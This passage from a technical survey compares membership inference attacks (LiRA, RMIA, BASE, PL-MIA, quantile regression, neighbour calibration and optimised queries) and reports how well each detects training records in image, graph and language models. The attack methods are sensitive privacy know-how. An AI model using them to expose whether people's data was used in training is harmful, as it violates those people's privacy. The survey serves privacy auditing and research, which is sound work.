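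The two studies disagree about how much worse the offline attack does than the online attack. Carlini and colleagues found that its TPR at 0.1% FPR was at most 20% lower with the same number of models. Jebreel, Sánchez, Khalil and colleagues found a TPR of 3.3%, less than a third of the online figure. Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, tested 12 combinations of dataset and network at a higher FPR of 1%. The average TPR was 21.6% offline and 26.6% online, which is close to Carlini and colleagues' result. The size of the gap seems to depend heavily on how the developer trains the model, but none of the three studies isolates the reason.

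Leakage also varies a lot between models that look equally good. Carlini and colleagues attacked many CIFAR-10 networks and plotted the TPR against the gap between training and test accuracy. Overfitted networks were generally more vulnerable to the attack, but some networks with identical gaps differed in TPR by a factor of 100. The CIFAR-10 models were also easier to attack at low FPRs than the ImageNet model, although their test accuracy was 90% and the ImageNet model's was only 65%.

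Unusual records were again the most exposed, as in the models that we can solve exactly. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 pictures to the CIFAR-10 training set and measured the separation between the two fitted distributions, |µ_in − µ_out| / (σ_in + σ_out). The separation was close to zero for ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, larger for similar pictures from ImageNet, and largest for CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, which a model can get right only by memorising them. An average over all records hides how exposed the unusual ones are. Jälkö and colleagues cite 2024 work by Aerni and colleagues in which the TPR at 0.1% FPR was 4% over the whole population but as high as 99.9% for single records.

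Language models trained on each text only once leak much less on average. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text. With 128 reference models and one pass over the data, LiRA's area under the ROC curve (AUC) ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with no steady trend in model size. Against a 44-million-parameter model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the data and 0.744 after two passes over half the data, which is the same total amount of training.

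### What each ingredient adds

LiRA differs from the loss-threshold attack in several ways, and Carlini and colleagues added the differences one at a time to see which mattered. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% with a single query. Texas and Purchase are the hospital and shopping records from earlier studies.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | WikiText-103 | Texas | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
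| One loss threshold for all records | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Threshold on the loss for each record | 1.7% | 7.4% | 1.0% | 14.9% | 2.7% |
| Threshold on the logit score for each record | 1.9% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 8.4% | 0.2% |
| Gaussian likelihood ratio on the logit score (online LiRA) | 5.6% | 24.1% | 1.4% | 33.2% | 4.1% |
| Offline LiRA | 4.7% | 18.9% | 1.2% | 24.6% | 1.4% |

The second row is MAST, the attack of Sablayrolles and colleagues, which needs reference models and raises the TPR above zero. The fourth row also accounts for how much each record's scores vary, which a per-record threshold does not, and this triples the TPR on CIFAR-10.

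The logit scale helps little without the Gaussian fit, and on three datasets it hurts. This is probably because it stretches out differences near certainty, which makes some records' scores vary widely from model to model. Without a correction for that spread, these records crowd the top of the ranking. Carlini and colleagues found that the Gaussian fit without the logit scale often hurts as well, so the two have to be used together.

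The scale doesn't affect the exact likelihood ratio, but it matters for LiRA because normal curves fit the true densities well on one scale and poorly on another. Suppose the logit scores of the record in the worked example are exactly normal. Then the losses in models trained without the record have a mean of 0.256 and a standard deviation of 0.347, with a long tail of high values. A normal curve with these parameters gives 23% of the models a negative loss, which is impossible. If the attacker fits normal curves to the losses, the observed confidence of 0.99 gets a ratio of about 32 instead of the correct 6.2. The error differs from record to record, so it distorts the ranking of records.

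Carlini and colleagues tried several such scales and got areas under the ROC curve between 68% and 72%, while the TPRs at low FPRs differed by orders of magnitude. Rounding can also make the logit useless, because a confidence very close to 1 may be stored as exactly 1, which makes 1 − p zero. They avoid this by adding up the probabilities of the wrong labels instead of subtracting p from 1. The two calculations are mathematically equal, but the sum needs the model's full list of probabilities.

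The loss sometimes works better than the logit score. When Hayes and colleagues attacked a 140-million-parameter language model, the loss gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.678 and the logits gave 0.576. The attacker averages the loss or the logits over all the words in a text, and an average of many terms tends towards a bell curve, which may be why the loss needs no rescaling here. After averaging, neither quantity can be calculated from the other, so the two attacks no longer use the same information. Switching to the logit scale also gained nothing on WikiText-103.

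### How many reference models are enough

With few reference models, the weak point of the method is the variance estimate. If the scores are normal, the usual estimate of a variance from n models has a relative standard error of √(2/(n − 1)), which is 82% for four models, 25% for 32 and 13% for 128. If the attacker in the worked example estimates σ_out as 1 instead of 1.5, the ratio for a score of 4.6 comes out as 27 instead of 6.2. An estimate this low or lower has a probability of 28% with four models and 0.3% with 32. Over thousands of records, some will get spuriously high ratios because of such underestimates, and an attacker looking for a low FPR will label those records as members.

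Carlini and colleagues found that the TPR drops quickly below 64 reference models (32 with the record and 32 without). They therefore kept a separate pair of means for each record but estimated only two variances, one over all members and one over all non-members. These shared variances are wrong for most records but much less noisy. With them, an attack using 16 models did nearly as well as the best attack. Above 64 models, separate variances work slightly better. With 1,024 models, LiRA found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 with separate variances and 7.9% with shared ones.

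Brännvall examined this trade-off with between 4 and 254 reference models, comparing LiRA with simpler versions that estimate fewer numbers per record. The simplest is equivalent to two other attacks, BASE and RMIA with its standard setting. At low FPRs, on all 12 combinations of dataset and network, the simpler versions tended to do better with 8 models and the more complex ones with 254, with the order reversing at around 32 to 64 models. He also replaced the abrupt switch from shared to separate variances with a weighted mixture that relies more on the record's own variance as the number of models grows. With 64 models, the mixture beat LiRA on all 12 combinations and raised the average TPR at an FPR of 1% from 26.6% to 27.2%. Both methods used the same scores from the same models, so LiRA was not making full use of them.

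For language models, Hayes and colleagues found an area under the curve of 0.594 with 4 reference models and 0.678 with 64. Increasing the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved it by only 0.2%.

These numbers matter because of the computation they require. A CIFAR-10 model takes six minutes to train, so 256 of them take about 26 hours on one machine, which is feasible. For larger models, the attack can take hundreds of times as much computation as training the target. Bertran and colleagues didn't have enough computing power to repeat the 2021 ImageNet experiment with 64 models, so they ran LiRA with two to eight and took the result for 64 from the published curve.

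Instead of fitting a normal curve, an attacker could count how many models trained without the record give a score at least as extreme as the target model's, as in attack R of Ye and colleagues. But with N such models, the smallest nonzero fraction the attacker can observe is 1/N, so measuring an FPR of 0.1% takes at least 1,000 models, and 0.001% takes at least 100,000. With 128 models, we would expect 0.13 to fall in the most extreme 0.1% of the distribution, so usually none do. Long and colleagues extended the observed distribution with flexible curves, but according to Carlini and colleagues, these overfit easily and are inaccurate beyond the data.

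LiRA reaches low FPRs by assuming that the tail of the score distribution is normal. Brännvall tested this assumption for each record, with about 128 scores from each of the in- and out-distributions. For one network on CIFAR-10, a standard test rejected normality for about 6% of the records, when 5% would fail by chance. For another on CIFAR-100, it rejected normality for 74% of the in-distributions, which had heavy tails. LiRA still did well there, which Brännvall attributes to the target model's score usually lying in the middle of its distribution, where the normal curve fits. But a member that stands out has a score in the middle of its in-distribution and far out in the tail of its out-distribution, so the denominator of the ratio depends on a part of the curve that the attacker has hardly observed.

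Noise in the estimates also makes repeated runs of the attack give different results. Jebreel, Sánchez, Khalil and colleagues cite a comparison of six strong attacks, including LiRA, in which two runs at an FPR of 0.1% agreed on fewer than 40% of the records that either run identified as members. In their own experiments, the lists of records identified as members at extremely low FPRs were also unstable, but the ranking of records by likelihood ratio was more consistent. An auditor who wants to protect the most exposed people should therefore not rely on a list from a single run.

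### What a measured rate can establish

The researchers know which records are members in these experiments, so they can measure an attack's TPR and FPR directly. If LiRA finds 5.6% of members with one query at an FPR of 0.1%, the best attack on the same output finds at least 5.6% at that FPR, within sampling error. LiRA therefore gives a lower bound on leakage. A low TPR is harder to interpret, because the output may contain little information about membership or the attack may use it badly.

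Jebreel, Sánchez, Khalil and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with more varied image distortions and other standard measures against overfitting. Test accuracy rose slightly, from 93.6% to 94.1%, and LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. Fine-tuning a network already trained on ImageNet reduced the TPR to 0.5%. Some of this 20-fold fall surely reflects less leakage. But LiRA with shared variances had a higher TPR than LiRA with separate ones on both kinds of model, at 3.5% against 2.7% and 0.8% against 0.5%. So even with 256 reference models, the standard attack was not the best attack on these scores, and nobody knows how much better the true ratio would do.

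When adding reference models stops raising the TPR, the attacker has good estimates of the two means and two variances, but these may not fully describe the distributions. The plateau could be the best TPR the score allows, or only the best that normal curves fitted to the score allow, and adding more reference models doesn't show which.

Differential privacy gives an upper bound on an attack's TPR, but the bound is often far above what attacks achieve. Brännvall trained one CIFAR-10 network with a guarantee of ε = 6.7, which allows a TPR of up to 99.9% at an FPR of 1%. LiRA reached 1.0%, the same as guessing. Audits with planted records can come close to the bound, so it isn't necessarily loose in the worst case. For ordinary records, the highest achievable TPR is somewhere between 1.0% and 99.9%, and neither the bound nor LiRA narrows this range.

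LiRA's TPR is a lower bound only for the game used in the experiment. In most experiments, including those of 2021, every model trains on a random half of one fixed dataset. Two such models share half of their training records on average, so their outputs vary less than those of models trained on fresh samples from the population. Jälkö and colleagues show that drawing N records from a pool of M multiplies the variance due to the choice of training data by about 1 − N/M, which is one half in the usual design. Suppose that, with fresh samples, adding a record to the training set shifts its mean score by one standard deviation. In the experiment the shift would be 1.41 standard deviations, and the best TPR at an FPR of 0.1% would be 4.7% instead of 1.8%.

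In their measurements on medical images and census data, the average area under the ROC curve was too high, as predicted, and the error grew as the models used a larger share of the pool. Dividing the variances by 1 − N/M removed most of the error on the images. On the census data, it overcorrected when the share was large, because part of the variation there comes from the training procedure and doesn't depend on the pool. They recommend at least the simple correction for any attack based on reference models. The uncorrected figure is still right for an attacker whose pool contains the whole training set, but it may not be a lower bound for an attacker who can only sample from the wider population.

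## Other ways to estimate the ratio

Several attacks find more members than LiRA on the same benchmarks. This doesn't contradict the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which applies to the test that uses the exact densities, whereas LiRA uses four estimated numbers per record. Another attack can estimate the same ratio better, especially when the attacker has only a few reference models. Some attacks also query the target model on other records, which gives them more information than a single output provides.

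### RMIA and the record that took the target's place

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, proposed an attack called RMIA that describes non-membership differently. If the target record z is not in the training set, some other record z′ from the population must be there instead. Each possible z′ gives a separate hypothesis, and the attacker tests membership against each one with a pairwise ratio:

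LR(z, z′) = P(θ | z) / P(θ | z′)

Here P(θ | z) is the probability that training produces the target model θ when z is in the training set and the other records are random draws. By Bayes' rule, P(θ | z) equals P(z | θ) · P(θ) / P(z), and P(θ) cancels in the ratio. For P(z | θ) the attacker uses p(z), the target model's true-label confidence on z. For P(z) the attacker uses p̄(z), the average confidence on z over the reference models, half of them trained with z and half without. The ratio becomes

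LR(z, z′) = [p(z) / p̄(z)] / [p(z′) / p̄(z′)]

The attacker draws many records z′ and calculates

score(z) = share of the records z′ for which LR(z, z′) ≥ γ

and answers "member" if the score reaches a cut-off β. The constant γ is at least 1, and Zarifzadeh and colleagues mostly use 2. Suppose the target model's confidence on z is 0.95 and the reference models average 0.60, while the two numbers for some z′ are 0.80 and 0.85. The pairwise ratio is 1.58/0.94 = 1.68, so this z′ counts in favour of membership at γ = 1 but not at γ = 2.

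The offline version uses only models trained without z. It assumes that training on a record closes a fixed share of the gap between the average confidence and 1, which gives

p̄(z) = ½ [(1 + a) · p̄_out(z) + (1 − a)]

where p̄_out is the average over models trained without z. The attacker chooses a by treating one reference model as a practice target and keeping the value that works best against it. Zarifzadeh and colleagues used 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for ImageNet. At a = 1 the formula assumes that training on the record doesn't raise the average confidence at all.

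*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, which introduces RMIA, argues that LiRA loses power by averaging over all possible replacements z′ instead of testing them one by one. This can't be true of the exact ratio in the membership game, because the out-distribution there is the average of P(θ | z′) over the population, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma proves that dividing by this average gives the most powerful test. RMIA's advantage must therefore come from how it estimates the ratio or from its extra queries on other records.

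The extra queries don't explain much. For one target model, the score never falls as p(z)/p̄(z) rises, so comparing z with other records can create ties between targets but can't reverse their order. A small comparison set creates many ties. With 254 reference models and one query per record on CIFAR-10, RMIA's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.587 with 25 comparison records, 0.683 with 2,500 and 0.692 with 25,000. The comparison does let the attacker choose a cut-off beforehand, because at γ = 1 the FPR is about 1 − β.

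Zarifzadeh and colleagues also calculated the pairwise ratio directly, by fitting normal curves to the scores of z and z′ as LiRA does. With 64 reference models, this was slightly better than the version based on average confidence. With four models it was worse on every dataset, because so few models are enough to estimate an average confidence but not a variance. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 6.6% lower.

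### One reference model or hundreds

The next table gives results on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten target models, with 18 altered versions of each picture as queries. In the first three rows, RMIA runs offline, meaning it uses only models trained without the target record. LiRA runs offline in the first row and online in the others.

| Reference models | LiRA, AUC | RMIA, AUC | LiRA, TPR at 0.01% FPR | RMIA, TPR at 0.01% FPR |
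|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.532 | 0.686 | 0.48% | 1.19% |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.701 | 0.76% | 1.71% |
| 4 | 0.670 | 0.710 | 1.38% | 2.91% |
| 254 (both online) | 0.720 | 0.723 | 3.39% | 4.31% |

With 254 models, RMIA's advantage in AUC nearly disappears, and on CIFAR-100 LiRA has the higher AUC, 0.915 against 0.910. We would expect the gap to close if the two attacks approximate the same quantity and LiRA needs more data to do so. RMIA's remaining advantage at very low FPRs is less certain. With a single query on CIFAR-10, RMIA found 2.26% of members at an FPR of 0.01% and LiRA found 1.78%, with standard deviations of 0.43 and 0.70 percentage points over the ten target models.

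RMIA's advantage is larger in the offline comparison. With one query and 127 models trained without the target record, RMIA had an AUC of 0.687 and offline LiRA had 0.561. When Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the code published by Carlini and colleagues, they got much weaker offline results than those in the original paper, so part of the advantage may depend on training details that differ between the two papers.

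Reference models take a lot of compute to train on ImageNet. With four of them, RMIA reached an AUC of 0.750 and online LiRA reached 0.714. At an FPR of 0.01%, however, RMIA identified only 0.45% of members.

### BASE

Lassila and colleagues reached nearly the same attack from another direction. They start from the theorem of Sablayrolles and colleagues, in which the log ratio is the record's typical loss minus its observed loss, divided by the temperature T. Their attack, BASE, sets T to 1 and estimates the typical loss from K reference models φ₁, …, φ_K:

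score(z) = −ℓ(θ, z) − ln[ (1/K) · Σₖ exp(−ℓ(φₖ, z)) ]

Since the loss is −ln p, exp(−ℓ) is simply the confidence p. The sum is then the average confidence over the reference models, and the score is

score(z) = ln p(z) − ln p̄(z)

This is the logarithm of RMIA's p(z)/p̄(z). Lassila and colleagues prove that the two attacks are equivalent at γ = 1. For any cut-off on one score, some cut-off on the other classifies every record the same way, so the ROC curves are identical. RMIA needs the target model's output on the whole comparison population, while BASE needs only its output on the target record. For other values of γ, RMIA can give the same score to two records that BASE scores differently, but by the argument above it cannot rank them in the opposite order.

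The theorem connects both attacks to an optimal rule, but only under Sablayrolles and colleagues' assumption about training, with T equal to 1 and the other training records known or irrelevant. The online versions also depart from that rule because half of their reference models were trained on the record, while the typical loss in the theorem is an average over models trained without it. If the models trained on the record are nearly certain of its label, p̄ is at least about 0.5, so p/p̄ can't exceed about 2 however strong the evidence.

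The record in the LiRA example has a mean logit score of 5 in models trained with it and 2 in models trained without it, and its average confidence over both kinds of model is 0.90. When its confidence p rises from 0.99 to 0.999, p/p̄ rises only from 1.10 to 1.11, while the ratio of the two normal densities rises from 6.2 to 51. This does not change how scores for the same record are ordered, because p/p̄ still rises with p. Across records, however, BASE and RMIA can rank a hard record with moderate evidence of membership above this one with very strong evidence.

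On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Lassila and colleagues report that BASE matches or exceeds LiRA and RMIA. They also tested it on models that classify the nodes of a graph, where each record is a node, such as a paper in a citation network. They selected target models with a gap of at least eight percentage points between training and test accuracy, because the attacks' results were hard to tell apart on models that generalized better. The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

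| Network | LiRA, 8 models | BASE, 8 models | LiRA, 128 models | BASE, 128 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 8.2% | 15.7% | 35.5% | 19.8% |
| Citeseer | 15.7% | 20.0% | 47.5% | 24.0% |
| Pubmed | 1.2% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Flickr | 1.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Amazon-Photo | 2.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 2.5% |
| GitHub | 1.0% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 2.1% |

With 8 reference models, BASE is ahead on every dataset, though barely on Amazon-Photo. With 128, LiRA finds about twice as many members as BASE on Cora and Citeseer, the two smallest networks. Lassila and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to how well normal curves fit the scores. BASE gains little between 8 and 128 models, which supports this explanation. It estimates only one average per record, and once that estimate is good, the remaining error comes from its formula. LiRA has more room to improve with extra models, and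 its formula is better where the normal curves fit.

In a network, training on one node also changes the model's predictions for its neighbours. Lassila and colleagues therefore derived G-BASE, which adds the change in the neighbours' losses to the target's own loss. On Pubmed with 8 models, G-BASE found 5.2% of members at an FPR of 1%, compared with 2.9% for BASE. However, the attacker has to query the model on several versions of the neighbourhood.

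### Learning the threshold from non-members

The quantile-regression attack of Bertran and colleagues needs no imitations of the target model. The attacker queries the target model on records known to be outside the training set, then trains a regression model to predict, from a record's features, the score that only a fraction α of similar non-members exceed. The attacker labels a record a member if the target model's score on it is above the predicted threshold.

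The regression learns this threshold by minimizing a penalty. If it predicts a threshold q and the non-member's score is s, the penalty is (1 − α)(s − q) when s is above q and α(q − s) when s is below. Increasing q slightly lowers the penalty at a rate of 1 − α for each score above q and raises it at a rate of α for each score below, so the total penalty is smallest when a fraction α of the scores lies above q. The attacker therefore does not need to know how the developer trained the target model.

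Attack R of Ye and colleagues sets each record's threshold from many models' scores on that record, whereas here the model stays fixed and the records vary. The predicted threshold is correct only if the scores of similar records under one model vary as much as the score of one record does across models.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues compared quantile regression with RMIA using one reference model. On CIFAR-10, quantile regression had an AUC of 0.615 and found 0.08% of members at an FPR of 0.01%, while RMIA had an AUC of 0.686 and found 1.19%. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, where quantile regression had an AUC of 0.708 to RMIA's 0.722 and also beat online LiRA with two reference models. Quantile regression requires the attacker to train one regression model for each FPR of interest, plus several more for tuning, and adding reference models can't improve it.

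Like offline LiRA, the attack ignores the in-distribution, so it can't focus its accusations on the records whose members are easiest to detect. Suppose half of the candidates behave like the first record in the LiRA example, and the other half like the second, whose mean score rises only from 2 to 2.3 with training. Even with perfect thresholds, an attacker who allows an FPR of 0.1% on every record finds 5.1% of members in the first group and 0.2% in the second, or 2.6% overall. At the same overall FPR, the likelihood-ratio test makes practically all of its false positives in the first group and finds 4.7% of members overall.

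### Pairwise likelihood ratios

Niu and colleagues combined LiRA's ratio with RMIA's comparisons in an attack called PL-MIA. Their starting point is that p/p̄ doesn't use variance contraction, the tendency of scores to vary less among models trained with a record. Let η be the rise in the mean score from training on the record, in standard deviations of the out-distribution, and let ρ be the in-distribution's standard deviation divided by the out-distribution's. If the scores are normal, the average log ratio for members exceeds the average for non-members by

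[(1 − ρ²)² + η²(1 + ρ²)] / (2ρ²)

The record in the LiRA example has η = 2 and ρ = 0.67, which gives a difference of 6.8. If training raised the mean by the same amount but didn't reduce the spread, the difference would be 4. For the logarithm of p/p̄, the corresponding difference doesn't depend on ρ in their first-order approximation.

PL-MIA works as follows.

1. The attacker calculates LiRA's log ratio for the target record and for each of many non-members.
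2. The attacker subtracts each non-member's log ratio from the target's and divides by the standard deviation that such differences have between two non-members.
3. Assuming that these differences are normal, the attacker converts each result to a one-sided p-value P.
4. The attacker averages tan(π(0.5 − P)) over all comparisons and answers "member" if the average exceeds tan(π(0.5 − α)).

The last step combines the P-values with the Cauchy combination rule. RMIA counts a comparison that the target barely wins the same as one it wins by a wide margin. Here a difference of two standard deviations contributes about 14 and a difference of three contributes about 236, so a few strong comparisons can decide the result. The cut-off would give an FPR of exactly α if the P-values were independent and exactly uniform for non-members, but they aren't independent because they all involve the same target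 record. In the experiments the actual FPR stayed below α on all three datasets, so an attacker could use this cut-off without setting aside more non-members.

Niu and colleagues trained 254 reference models for each dataset and attacked ten target models, again using several versions of each image. The table gives the TPR at zero false positives.

| Dataset | LiRA | RMIA | PL-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|
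| CIFAR-10 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.6% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 3.0% | 4.3% | 5.5% |

The AUCs of the three attacks were within about one percentage point of each other. On shopping records with decision-tree models instead of neural networks, the gap at low FPRs was larger. For the deepest trees, at an FPR of 0.01%, PL-MIA found 31.3% of members, RMIA found 23.1% and LiRA found 3.8%.

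It is hard to see how the comparisons with other records could have produced the gains over LiRA. With the target model and comparison records fixed, PL-MIA's score increases with the target's own log ratio, so it should rank records exactly as that ratio does. Niu and colleagues make the same point in their proof, where they treat counting wins as an increasing transformation that preserves the attack's power. Yet when they added the counting step to LiRA's ratio on CIFAR-10, the TPR rose from 2.0% to 3.3%, and the Cauchy rule added only 0.1 points more.

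The most likely explanation is that the two implementations don't calculate the same ratio. With four reference models on CIFAR-100, LiRA identified 3.7% of members at an FPR of 0.01% and PL-MIA identified 0.01%, probably because they estimate variances differently. Resampling the comparison records for each target, or combining the 18 queries differently, could also matter. So the results show that LiRA's usual implementation can be improved, but they don't show that comparing records causes the improvement.

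Like LiRA, PL-MIA needs many models. On CIFAR-100 at 0.01% FPR, RMIA had a higher TPR with 16 models (10.8% against 4.3%), while PL-MIA had a higher TPR with 64 (13.2% against 11.8%). PL-MIA also did somewhat worse where the normal assumption was weaker. When Niu and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 records by how closely their scores followed normal curves, the attack's TPR at 0.1% FPR was 9.6% for the best-fitting third and 7.5% for the worst.

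Studies also disagree about how much the choice of γ matters. Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that RMIA's results barely change across moderate values of γ. Niu and colleagues found that its TPR at zero false positives depends heavily on γ and is below LiRA's at γ = 1. Tied scores could explain Niu and colleagues' result. At γ = 1, every target whose p/p̄ exceeds that of all comparison records gets the maximum score. The highest-ranked non-member also gets this score, so no cut-off separates it from the members tied with it. A larger γ breaks many of these ties.

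### Neighbours instead of reference models

For very large models, training even one reference model may take too much compute. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) avoids reference models by querying the target model on n similar records, or neighbours. The attack fits a normal curve to those n scores and calculates, as in offline LiRA, how extreme the tested record's score is on that curve.

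Attacks that compare a record with its neighbours rely on the model's score changing smoothly between similar records, so that its score on a nearby non-member resembles the score that a model trained without the target would give the target. A neighbour that is too distant may be easier or harder for the model than the target. Training on the target also raises the score of a neighbour that is too close, which hides the evidence of membership. The best distance differs between records and depends on membership, which the attacker doesn't know, so Rita and colleagues couldn't find a rule for setting it in advance.

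The neighbours came from two sources. The first was the test set, which supplied the pictures of the target's class that were most similar to it according to a separate image model. The second was an image generator, Stable Diffusion, which adds noise to the target picture and then removes it to produce a variation. Adding more noise gives a more distant neighbour.

Their experiments used 500 deliberately mislabelled target pictures from each of three datasets, and 64 models per setting, each trained on a random half of the 500. One set of models had no defence, another used RelaxLoss (a training method meant to reduce leakage), and a third used DP-SGD. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. The baseline, from a 2023 auditing method by Steinke and colleagues, scores each picture by its loss alone.

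| Setting | Loss alone | Test-set neighbours | Generated neighbours | Offline LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 23.4% | 78.9% | 82.6% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100, no defence | 99.3% | 74.9% | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| CINIC-10, no defence | 22.9% | 65.2% | 70.8% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10, RelaxLoss | 1.1% | 20.2% | 20.0% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DP-SGD | 0.7% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 12.2% |

On undefended CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 models, neighbour attacks recover most of the benefit of reference models. On CIFAR-100 they do worse than the loss alone, which already identifies almost every member. Against DP-SGD, offline LiRA identifies six times as many members as the better neighbour attack. The lower bound on ε from the CIFAR-10 audits was 1.29 using the loss, 1.49 using test-set neighbours, 1.39 using generated neighbours, and 2.99 using LiRA.

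The experiment's design probably makes the method look better than it is. Its targets are mislabelled images, which Carlini and colleagues found much easier to attack than ordinary ones, so even a rough estimate of the out-distribution is good enough. The results for generated neighbours are also the best from 36 generator settings, and an attacker who doesn't know which records are members couldn't choose the best setting this way.

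Rita and colleagues improved the attack's results by querying the neighbours on a copy of the model saved early in training, before it had memorised much. With generated neighbours, this raised the TPR on undefended CIFAR-10 models from 82.6% to 85.0%. An outside attacker rarely has such a copy, but a developer auditing its own model can easily save one.

### What each estimate requires

The attacks differ in what they estimate, how many models they need and how many times they query the target model. The query counts below are for one version of the target record. The attacker can reuse the results of queries on comparison records for every target.

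| Attack | What the attacker estimates | Models trained | Queries to the target model | What must hold to approach the true ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online LiRA | Mean and variance of the in- and out-distributions | Usually 64 or more | 1 | Scores are normal, and there are enough models to estimate each variance |
| RMIA | Average confidence over reference models | 1 to 254 in the tests | 1, plus 1 per comparison record | The training assumption of Sablayrolles and colleagues holds with T = 1, and the comparison set is large |
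| BASE | The same average | 4 to 128 in the graph tests | 1 | The same training assumption |
| Quantile regression | One quantile of the out-distribution | No reference models, but one regression model per FPR and more for tuning | 1, plus 1 per non-member used for fitting | Gives only a threshold, which is right for a record if its ratio rises with the score and similar records' scores vary as its own does across models |
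| PL-MIA | The same four numbers as LiRA, for the target and the comparison records | 254 in the main tests | 1, plus 1 per comparison record | The same as for LiRA |
| Neighbour calibration | Mean and variance of the out-distribution | None | 1, plus 1 per neighbour | Gives only a p-value, which is right for a record if its neighbours' scores follow its out-distribution and the ratio rises with the score |

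LiRA and PL-MIA model the scores as Gaussian, so adding reference models brings them closer to the true ratio only to the extent that the scores are Gaussian. RMIA and BASE are limited instead by their assumption about training, and they reach that limit with far fewer models. BASE, which gets RMIA's ranking from a single query, is therefore the better choice with fewer than about 16 reference models, while a Gaussian ratio with carefully estimated variances is better with hundreds.

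## Evidence on attackers who see more or less than one output

Most of the attacks so far query the target model on the target record and use only the true-label confidence. The likelihood-ratio test makes the best use of that confidence, but a different query might reveal more. Attackers may also see less than a confidence, such as only the predicted label, or much more, such as the model's parameters.

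### Choosing the query

The easy record from the earlier two-record example has a mean logit score of 4 in models trained without it and 5 in models trained with it, with a variance of 1 in both cases. The best attack has an advantage of 0.38 and finds 1.8% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. Suppose the attacker instead queries a slightly altered version of the picture, on which the mean score is 0 in models trained without the original and 2 in models trained with it, again with a variance of 1. The best test on this output has an advantage of 0.68 and finds 14% of members at the same FPR. Nearly every model classifies the original correctly, so its score depends little on the training data. The altered picture is harder to classify, and training on the original helps more.

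Developers often train image models on shifted and mirrored copies of each picture, so an attacker can query those copies too. On CIFAR-10, querying the mirror image as well as the original raised LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 5.6% to 7.5%. Using 18 copies raised it to 8.4%, and using 162 gave no further gain.

We would expect such a plateau if the scores of the copies are strongly correlated. Suppose membership shifts each copy's score by η standard deviations, and any two scores have correlation r. The average of m scores then shifts by

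η · √(m / (1 + (m − 1)r))

standard deviations. With r = 0.8, two copies increase the shift by 5%, 18 copies by 11% and 162 copies by 12%. LiRA's formula treats the scores as independent, which overstates the evidence, and by different amounts for different records if the correlation varies.

In *Canary in a Coalmine* (Wen, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), the attacker computes the query by adjusting the target picture's pixels step by step, so that reference models trained with the target picture respond to the adjusted version as differently as possible from those trained without it. An unrestricted search fails because a CIFAR picture has 3,072 pixel values, far more than the number of reference models. The search easily finds a picture that separates the reference models perfectly but gets a random confidence from any other model. The attack therefore limits how far each pixel value can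 move from the original and uses only a few randomly chosen reference models at each step. The attacker then runs LiRA on the optimised pictures.

They used 64 reference models and ten queries per picture. The offline version optimises the query only against models trained without the target.

| Setting | LiRA, AUC | Optimised queries, AUC | LiRA, TPR at 1% FPR | Optimised queries, TPR at 1% FPR |
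|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, online | 0.744 | 0.763 | 17.8% | 22.0% |
| CIFAR-100, online | 0.947 | 0.949 | 53.9% | 56.8% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), online | 0.563 | 0.581 | 4.0% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10, offline | 0.554 | 0.615 | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-100, offline | 0.796 | 0.826 | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| MNIST, offline | 0.508 | 0.546 | 2.7% | 3.1% |

Random noise of the same size left LiRA's result on CIFAR-10 unchanged, at 17.9%, so the gain comes from the optimisation.

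The attack works only if a query that separates the reference models also separates versions of the target model trained with and without the example. Wen and colleagues expected this to depend on how similar the class boundaries are across separately trained networks of the same architecture. In the online attack, the gain in TPR shrank from 4.1 percentage points for the most consistent architecture to about 0.4 for the two least consistent ones. In the offline attack, however, TPR rose the most for one of those two, from 9.8% to 15.2%. Optimising the query also takes much more computation than shifting or mirroring an image, and it may be hard to apply to text and tables, whose entries often can't change by small amounts.

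### When the model reveals less

*On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (Zhu, Guo et al., 2024) compares three attackers who each make one query on the target record. The first sees the confidences for all labels, the second sees only the true-label confidence, and the third sees a decision set, which lists the labels whose confidence is at least a threshold q. The first attacker can work out what the other two see, so its best test must do at least as well as theirs. The lemma doesn't rank the other two, because neither can work out what the other sees.

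To compare them, Zhu and colleagues assume that the confidences follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over lists of probabilities that add up to one. Three quantities describe the target record:

- ε_a, the probability that a record with these features has some other label, which measures how ambiguous the record is;
- ε_e, which measures how much the confidences vary between models trained on different samples;
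- Δ, the relative amount by which models trained on the record are overconfident about its label.

Dividing the two Dirichlet densities gives simple log ratios. With a = Δ(1 − ε_a)/ε_e, they are

all confidences: ln ratio = a · [ln p − average of ln p_k over the wrong labels k] + constant

true-label confidence: ln ratio = a · ln(p / (1 − p)) + constant

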